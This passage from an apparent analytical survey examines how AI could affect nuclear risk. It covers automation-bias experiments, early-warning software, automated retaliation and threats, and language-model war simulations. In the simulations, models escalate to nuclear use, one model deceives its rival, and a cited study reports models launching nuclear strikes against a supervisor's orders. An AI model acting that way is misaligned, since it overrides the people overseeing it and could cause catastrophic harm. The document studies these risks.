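The model is more useful for showing how AI could change the risk, which depends on the product of *r* and *q*. AI could lower one while raising the other. If software made false alarms ten times rarer but leaders became twenty times as likely to believe each one, the annual risk would double. Whether people would trust a machine that much depends on the strength of automation bias.

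### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft and some of its features were hidden.

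After each answer, most participants received a suggestion and could change their minds. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right. A control group received no suggestion.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. When the adviser was an AI, their reliance on it rose and then fell with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants also changed their answers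 more often when told that the adviser was well tested.

The suggestion was sometimes right, however, so switching was not necessarily an error. The curve shows how much people relied on AI, which is only indirect evidence that they relied on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues directly measured how often people followed wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the aircraft. Across all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted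 for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that the public followed it in 18.2 per cent and the cadets in 8.3 per cent.

The result counts against the idea that soldiers will obey whatever a machine recommends. But, as the paper acknowledges, it does not establish that training made the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets already knew more about AI. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert.

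The more common mistake in both groups was to reject correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It happened in about 45 per cent of the counted rounds among the public and 44 per cent among the cadets, although some participants may have rejected the advice because they were confident in their own answer. Both mistakes have killed people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the warship USS *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries, whose crews habitually deferred to the automated settings, misidentified aircraft and killed three people.

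Two findings are less reassuring for nuclear warning than the overall result. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), which is sensible only if the description is true. Nobody can test an attack-warning system against real nuclear attacks. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If this holds for warning officers, *q* could rise as *r* falls. These experiments found far smaller effects than the twentyfold increase in the invented example, but they did not test people who had watched a system perform perfectly for years.

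### How automation could make nuclear command safer

AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks while saving time. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and other software that would monitor the sensors for signs of malfunction. The monitoring software might have flagged the faulty chip of 1980 within seconds. Schwartz and Horowitz list other possible uses, such as finding weaknesses in a state's own command network or checking satellite images for arms control violations.

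One argument for automating retaliation is that it could let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm. A government that fears losing its command system in a first strike has a reason to launch early, which it would not have if a machine guaranteed retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave too little time to respond. Few scholars agree with them. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems, insist that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

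As with filtering, the case for AI in early warning is strongest for narrow tasks that developers can test, such as recognising a rocket or a faulty sensor. Agahi points out that AI may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat.

The benefits also depend on how governments organise the work around the software. AI adds a check only if its results can differ from those of existing checks, so officers should also receive sensor data by other routes. Operators need to know how often the AI is wrong, including in conditions unlike those in which it was tested. The time it saves must give decision-makers longer to decide, rather than shorten the timetable.

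### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic retaliation system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

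A human therefore made the final decision, but with little information beyond the machine's output. Senior Russian officers have since said that the system still exists. It is unknown whether Russia has added machine learning to it.

Perimeter was in one respect more cautious than launch on warning, because it required actual explosions rather than a prediction of them. Sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it. But its two conditions were not fully independent, so it was also vulnerable to common-mode failure. A single nuclear accident in the capital could have produced an explosion and cut off the leadership at the same moment, and the system would have treated this as a war.

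### Automated nuclear threats

A state could also use automation to frighten others. It is hard to credibly threaten a nuclear-armed country with a nuclear strike, because carrying out the threat would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat credible in the same way.

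Three survey experiments in the United Kingdom compared a nuclear threat that left the decision to a leader with one that AI would carry out automatically. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Every participant first read an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear use, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon immediately if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one version of the threat, the decision remained with Putin. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

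Being explicit made a clear difference. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying the warning fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Adding automation to an explicit threat had less consistent effects:

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use |
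|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation) | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

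Participants in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. Participants in the other two were not, which made those experiments harder tests.

The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the people who would have to respond. Those answers fit the steering-wheel theory poorly, because the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not consider it more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Neither explanation has been tested directly. When Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the study for a wider audience in 2026, they wrote that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, which is simpler than what they found among the MPs.

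The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to prove this to an adversary without revealing enough for the adversary to disable the system.

Even a small bargaining advantage could tempt a reckless leader to automate nuclear launch, despite the large risk of accident. A computer that launches whenever a detector reports an attack would launch on every false alarm. With the illustrative detector described earlier, about 91 per cent of its launches would be due to false alarms.

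### A leader with minutes and one assessment

Most proposals for keeping AI safe in nuclear command rely on "human control". Suppose a president is told that a system has detected an incoming attack and that it recognises 99 per cent of attacks. The president has six minutes to decide how to respond. By law and doctrine the decision is entirely the president's, but nobody can offer a second source to confirm the warning.

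The president can refuse to launch, but has hardly any basis for doing so. The 99 per cent figure is the proportion of attacks that the system detects, not the probability that an attack is under way. That probability could be 9 per cent, and the president cannot work it out without the false-alarm rate and some idea of how likely an attack was before the warning. Petrov had reasons to doubt his computer because he knew that it was new, he knew what a real attack should look like, and his radar showed nothing. Without such reasons, a human still makes the decision, but the system's output in effect determines it.

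Launch on warning makes it even harder for a leader to reject an alert, since wrongly dismissing a real attack may mean losing the weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) similarly criticizes the existing posture, in which officials must act within minutes on data from error-prone radars and satellites. Human control can therefore be nominal even without AI. More submarines or other forces that would survive an attack might strengthen that control as much as better software would, because they make waiting less risky.

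To have meaningful control, a leader would need at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the same software, an honest account of how often the system is wrong, and enough time to use both. The leader must also be able to refuse without giving up the ability to retaliate later. Kahn and colleagues warn that official instructions can cause harm if they require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual has automation bias.

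### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification. It covered only the decision itself, so a president who had six minutes to decide and a single machine assessment to go on would still comply with it. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command.

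American law goes slightly further. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on the authenticity of orders and the requirement for human action to carry out a president's decision. The policy therefore covers the transmission of orders, but it does not prohibit AI in early warning or assessment.

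In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems at every stage from sensor to launch, whether or not the systems use AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already endorsed human control, so they may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or both.

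American support for broader rules has also weakened. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only North Korea and Russia voted against a 2024 resolution on military AI in general. When the General Assembly adopted a similar resolution in 2025, the United States was one of five countries that voted against it.

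The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes, so it produced no agreed text on AI that could have committed the treaty's five nuclear-armed members. In October India, which is outside that treaty, told a UN meeting that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Members of a different treaty, which bans nuclear weapons, met around the start of December, with all nine nuclear-armed states absent. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu, says that 75 members urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons entirely under human control.

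## AI advice to commanders and language models in simulated crises

Shanahan's concern about AI outside the formal nuclear command system extends to conventional war. Leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons partly on what they believe about the fighting around them, and software increasingly supplies that information. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines this route to escalation, mostly by reasoning about what could go wrong. Most of the experimental evidence comes from researchers who put language models in charge of imaginary countries and record how often the models escalate.

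### How conventional advice can reach a nuclear decision

SIPRI divides decision-support systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems anticipate events, and prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Even a purely descriptive system can push a leader towards force, because layout and wording affect what people conclude. For example, a map that highlights a rival's missile launchers but omits the repair vehicles around them makes an attack look more likely. SIPRI adds that people who can question a system in ordinary language may easily overestimate its abilities.

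Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile's path follows physical laws. In a nuclear crisis, leaders most need to judge another government's intentions and resolve, and software is much worse at inferring these from the government's actions. A commander who has seen a system predict impact points correctly for months may trust it too much when it predicts that a rival is about to attack.

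Opacity makes such mistakes harder to catch. If a system recommends dispersing bombers without showing why, the commander cannot tell whether it accounted for an exercise the rival had announced in advance. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, adds to the problem. SIPRI points out that even users who fully understand a system's logic may not have time to check its output.

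A rival with similar software may be able to plan and order a strike in minutes, which would leave commanders less time to work out what is happening. SIPRI considers this most dangerous for states that can launch on warning, such as Russia and the United States. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to act on a mistake. States also differ in how many people must approve nuclear use, and SIPRI suggests that requiring several could catch some errors.

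SIPRI also warns that opaque recommendations can bias decision-makers towards acting. One plausible reason is how people ask for advice. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for options to deter Moscow. The officer will probably receive a list of actions that may not include waiting.

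US military plans may bring such advice close to nuclear command. The Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which aims to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the US armed services, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

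The American military reportedly relied on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. The system supplied commanders with information quickly, which offers some support for the claim about speed. But this was a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons, and faster information does not mean that commanders checked it less carefully or escalated when they would otherwise have waited. The war is therefore evidence that armed forces use these systems at scale, but only weak evidence about their effect on nuclear risk.

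### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started much of this research. In the study, eight imaginary nations, loosely based on real ones, interacted for 14 simulated days. A single language model controlled all eight in each run. The researchers tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow human preferences.

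Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Some runs began peacefully, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter write that Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times and scored every action, from −2 for peaceful moves such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

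All five models escalated to some degree, even when the scenario began peacefully, and the escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The nations tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most, but Rivera and colleagues treated it separately because developers do not normally deploy models in that form. They also cautioned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

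This study had no human participants, though SIPRI cites it as evidence that language models often chose more escalatory options than humans did. SIPRI may have meant *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne writes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that the models in that comparison were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, describing the same result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), write only that models can be more aggressive, and add that the models' answers shifted with changes to the scenario.

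Lamparth's experiment matters because, unlike the other simulations described here, it had a human baseline. But according to Jensen and colleagues, it offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether a language model is more willing than a human leader to use nuclear weapons.

### A nuclear crisis between two models

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One power resembled the United States of about 1960 and had the better nuclear forces, while the other resembled the Soviet Union and had the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

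On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options based on Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

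He also simulated accidents. Depending on how risky the players judged the situation, 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions moved up the ladder by one to three rungs. The player whose action had changed knew it was an accident, but the opponent did not.

The results depend greatly on what one counts as "going nuclear":

| Level reached | At least one side | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
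| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert or a test explosion | 100% of games | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use, meaning level 450 or higher | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike, for instance on cities | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | Three instances | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure counts games in which a model crossed the line for tactical nuclear use on Payne's ladder, not games that ended in all-out nuclear war. It may even overstate how many games included a nuclear strike. Threatening to destroy cities ranks above firing tactical weapons on the ladder, so a model that only made the threat would still cross the line. Payne records three cases in which a model made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

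Only one of the three instances of all-out war was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a game whose instructions stated that the side that struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the accident rule, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. It had deliberately escalated far enough for an accident to be catastrophic. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

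The models also never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The most accommodating action they took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did in 6.9 per cent of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

### What a deadline changes

In nine of Payne's games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline would win.

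GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models, and its median peak escalation level was 175, well short of nuclear use. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, its median peak rose to 900, and it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game. Claude reached about the same high level with or without a deadline, but it won all six games without one and only two of six with one.

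Failed predictions caused some of this. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Gemini had forecast a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. A military system that predicts a rival's actions from the rival's past behaviour could fail in the same way when the rival becomes desperate.

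However, Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and a shift in power between states. In one of the deadline games, defeat meant the destruction of the regime, and in another, an enemy nuclear attack seemed imminent. Both situations would encourage escalation even without a deadline. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the imminent-attack scenario that had no enforced deadline. That would be a better comparison, but the scenario is not among the nine open-ended games he lists.

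A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure that worries SIPRI. The models could reason as much on the last turn as on the first, but a loss on the last turn was final and they would face no later consequences for their actions. GPT-5.2 justified using nuclear weapons on the last turn of one game partly by arguing that "there is no future turn to recover". In a real crisis, the other side could still retaliate afterward. Payne's result is therefore better evidence about leaders who think they are about to lose permanently than about leaders who have six minutes to evaluate a warning.

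### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI used a simpler method. They asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 situations, 76 of which concerned escalation. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. Varying which real country was deciding and how alarming the description was produced 9,514 prompts. The researchers gave each prompt to every model five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

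In the escalation questions, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, making up 8 to 22 per cent of responses depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal.

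These figures are lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because they are shares of individual choices, while his is the share of games with at least one nuclear use. An average game in his tournament contained about 31 choices. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, and each choice were independent, a little under half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from his broader definition of nuclear use, each side's responses to the other's escalation, and the rules of the game, which gave territory to whichever side escalated further.

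The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once might not suspect that the next answer could be quite different. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

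Changing which country was deciding had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of responses recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was deciding, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In one check of answers given for China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response significantly increased the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or use for only three models, and by at most 8.3 percentage points.

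Elbaum and Panter report a different result from an earlier study, in which Jensen and other colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The models behaved most aggressively when acting as the United States or the United Kingdom. That study used older models and measured force in general, not nuclear options, but the contrast is still a reason not to generalise about which countries would receive the most dangerous advice.

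### Whether better instructions solve the problem

Elbaum and Panter argue that alarm about escalation is premature because users can reduce escalation without technical training. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' simulation from the peaceful starting point, with a small model, Mistral-7B, controlling all the nations. They ran the simulation ten times for each change they tested.

Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it chose what to do was the most effective change, reducing the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others reduced the score by 28 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

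They also lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to nearly 0. This cut the average score by 48 per cent and made the results less variable. Jensen and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of 1, so some of the inconsistency they found might disappear at a lower setting.

These simple changes greatly reduced escalation, but the nations still escalated over the 14 days. No nuclear actions occurred with the de-escalation instruction, but only about six had occurred across all ten runs without it, too few to be confident that none would occur in further runs. Elbaum and Panter tested one model and acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost, so less escalation does not necessarily mean better advice.

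The result is also less reassuring than Elbaum and Panter suggest. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve a model's escalation, other words can presumably increase it. Officers under pressure might use such words without noticing, for example by asking how to defeat an attack but not whether one is coming.

### From a model that decides to a model that advises

In most of these simulations, a model acts as an entire government. A real leader would hear from diplomats, generals and allies who disagree, and orders would pass through people who could question them. The model also has no real cities at risk. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but a sentence in a prompt probably does not affect a model the way fear of nuclear war affects a person. Payne suggests that the lack of such fear may explain why his models treated tactical nuclear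 weapons as ordinary tools.

The options a model is given and the language it reasons in can also affect its advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. The alternatives that models proposed across all the topics usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

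Findings about particular models also become outdated quickly. Developers have released newer models since all these tests, and Jensen and colleagues warn that their results apply to the versions they tested, not to later ones from the same company. Some evidence suggests that the general problem persisted in later models. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models newer than Rivera's and found that they sometimes took catastrophic actions in simulations, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

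Some of these findings would matter even if a human made every decision. An adviser is unreliable if it changes its answer when asked again or responds strongly to the wording of a question. A model that often suggests nuclear threats could present that option to a leader who would not otherwise have considered it. The win rates and the frequency of all-out war in Payne's games do not apply when a human makes the decisions, because they depend on the scoring rules and on two models responding to each other for many turns without human intervention.

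No one knows how much a model's tendencies would change a person's decision. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises, and that a leader who would not otherwise have made one follows that advice 1 time in 10. The advice would then cause a threat in 2 per cent of crises. If time pressure or opacity made the leader twice as likely to follow it, the figure would be 4 per cent with the same model. These numbers are invented, and none of the simulations measures how often leaders follow such advice. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research. The experiments on identifying aircraft give some idea of how often people accept wrong advice, but participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, and a leader has no comparable way to check a rival's intentions.

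### Two rivals with similar advisers

Two hostile states that used the same language model, or models trained on much the same text, might misread a crisis in the same way at the same time. This is an inference that none of these studies tests.

A flaw shared by both sides' AI advisers could make it more likely that both are wrong in the same crisis. Suppose, hypothetically, that each state's adviser wrongly concludes in 10 per cent of crises that the other side is preparing to attack. If the errors are independent, both advisers will be wrong in 1 per cent of crises. If half of each adviser's errors come from a shared flaw that always misleads both at once, and the rest are independent, both will be wrong in slightly more than 5 per cent of crises, and in those neither government would be calm enough to reassure the other.

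Yet the same overlap reduces the proportion of crises in which at least one adviser is wrong, from 19 per cent to about 15 per cent. Whether similar advisers make war more likely therefore depends on how wars start. Similarity helps slightly if one frightened government can start a war alone, because the errors fall in fewer crises, but it is dangerous if a rival that stays calm can usually stop the escalation.

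Jensen and colleagues compared every pair of their eight models and found statistically significant differences between the two models' answers to the escalation questions in 27 of the 28 pairs. Models from different developers are therefore not interchangeable. But two models can recommend force at different rates and still be misled by the same event. A single model can also give different advice to different states, as the gap between North Korea and the United States illustrates. Two governments using the same model would also give it different secret information.

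Payne's three games between copies of the same model had very different outcomes. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear part of the ladder on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But each model played only one such game, and these two games used different scenarios. In each of Rivera and colleagues' simulations, the same model played all eight nations, so there was no mixed group for comparison.

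Using similar models could even help the two sides understand each other. Payne describes how GPT-5.2 assumed that Claude reasoned as it did and mistook Claude's deliberate deception for poor judgment. That assumption might be more accurate if both sides used the same model as an adviser. Researchers could test the effect of sharing a model directly by giving two teams the same ambiguous event, whose true explanation the researchers know, and comparing how often both teams misinterpret it when they use the same model and when they use different ones.

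## Autonomous and AI-guided conventional weapons near nuclear forces

A conventional weapon can cause nuclear escalation when it threatens something the other side needs for nuclear retaliation, such as a missile submarine or a warning radar. Even in a purely conventional war, this can pressure that side to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. The attacker may not know that its target has a nuclear role. AI could increase the danger by making conventional weapons better at finding and reaching such targets, even if it plays no part in nuclear decisions.

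### Acton's argument from entanglement

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, gives an influential account of how this could happen. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that satellites, radars and communication links that serve both nuclear and conventional operations are vulnerable. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles and also alert defences to conventional ones. In a conventional war, each side therefore has a military reason to attack systems that the other side's nuclear forces rely on. China might destroy American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past missile defences. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks", because the harm to nuclear command is a side effect.

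Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, write that Russia or China could take the loss of a radar as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Moscow might then disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use, and any of these steps could convince Washington that Russia was about to strike first. They add that if the United States had destroyed Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might even begin the launch sequence for its missiles so it could fire them at very short notice.

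An attacker could also hit nuclear weapons by mistake. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton, quoted in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, imagines American forces hunting DF-26s that they wrongly believe carry conventional warheads. If they succeeded, they would unknowingly destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal.

The United States could also misread an attack that blinded its satellites, concluding that a nuclear strike was coming when China only wanted to win a conventional battle. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". American leaders might escalate even if they did not expect a nuclear strike. The United States plans to limit the harm from a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they launch, which requires working sensors and communications. Leaders who were losing those systems might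 escalate while they still had this option, a period Acton calls the "damage-limitation window".

Acton later added a preface to stop readers from concluding that such an operation would work. He thinks that it would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but that political leaders might not know this and might be reluctant to give it up.

No war of this kind has taken place, so this argument rests on war plans and the design of command systems. Acton and colleagues report that few people in Russia or China regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. They find this worrying because leaders who dismiss the risk in peacetime will do little to reduce it, and in wartime will be more inclined to interpret an ambiguous event as deliberate.

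### What AI and autonomy would add

Johnson and SIPRI think AI could help armed forces find mobile missile launchers, which are difficult targets because they move after a sensor spots them. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. This area grows with the square of the delay, so if automation cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures, but a shorter delay would still leave a much smaller area to search.

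Finding the launcher is harder than this calculation suggests. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The US Air Force's own survey of the air war could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any, and attributed most of the reported successes to decoys and similar-looking vehicles. Software that recognises launchers in images would help, but it would need a steady supply of images and would have to tell launchers from decoys.

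At sea, uncrewed vessels could wait for long periods near ports and straits, and machine learning might help detect a submarine's faint sounds in background noise. Acton and colleagues point out that an adversary may be unable to tell whether a search is for its attack submarines or for those that carry nuclear missiles. They add that commanders may use uncrewed vehicles more aggressively because no crew is at risk.

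Autonomy also makes it harder to tell whether anyone ordered an action. Suppose an uncrewed vessel follows a missile submarine for three days and then collides with it. The submarine's government will not know whether a commander ordered the pursuit, the software chose it within its instructions, or something malfunctioned. This doubt could calm the crisis by letting both sides treat the collision as an accident. But a state could also blame a malfunction for a deliberate probe, so its rival has less reason to believe that explanation even when it is true.

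The following table separates abilities that armed forces have shown in public from those that a disarming strike would require.

| Task | Shown in public | Still projected |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting parked bombers | Ukraine did this with small drones in 2025 | Destroying a whole bomber fleet at once |
| Attacking without a control signal | Ukraine says some of its drones did so | Large groups of drones that share out targets among themselves |
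| Finding mobile launchers | Software can pick out vehicles in images | Following nearly all of a state's launchers until weapons reach them |
| Finding submarines | Navies operate uncrewed underwater vehicles | Tracking every missile submarine on patrol |

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike must destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, because even one surviving missile could destroy a city. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 60 per cent for 10 launchers. The chance falls to about 0.6 per cent for 100 launchers, of which five would survive on average.

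This supports SIPRI's view that large and varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term, while the smaller forces of countries such as India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. But the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent could mislead in either direction. An attacker who discovers a telltale sign shared by all the launchers may find them all, whereas many could survive together if the attacker's software mistakes one decoy design for a real launcher.

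States can also build more weapons in response. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

### Operation Spiderweb

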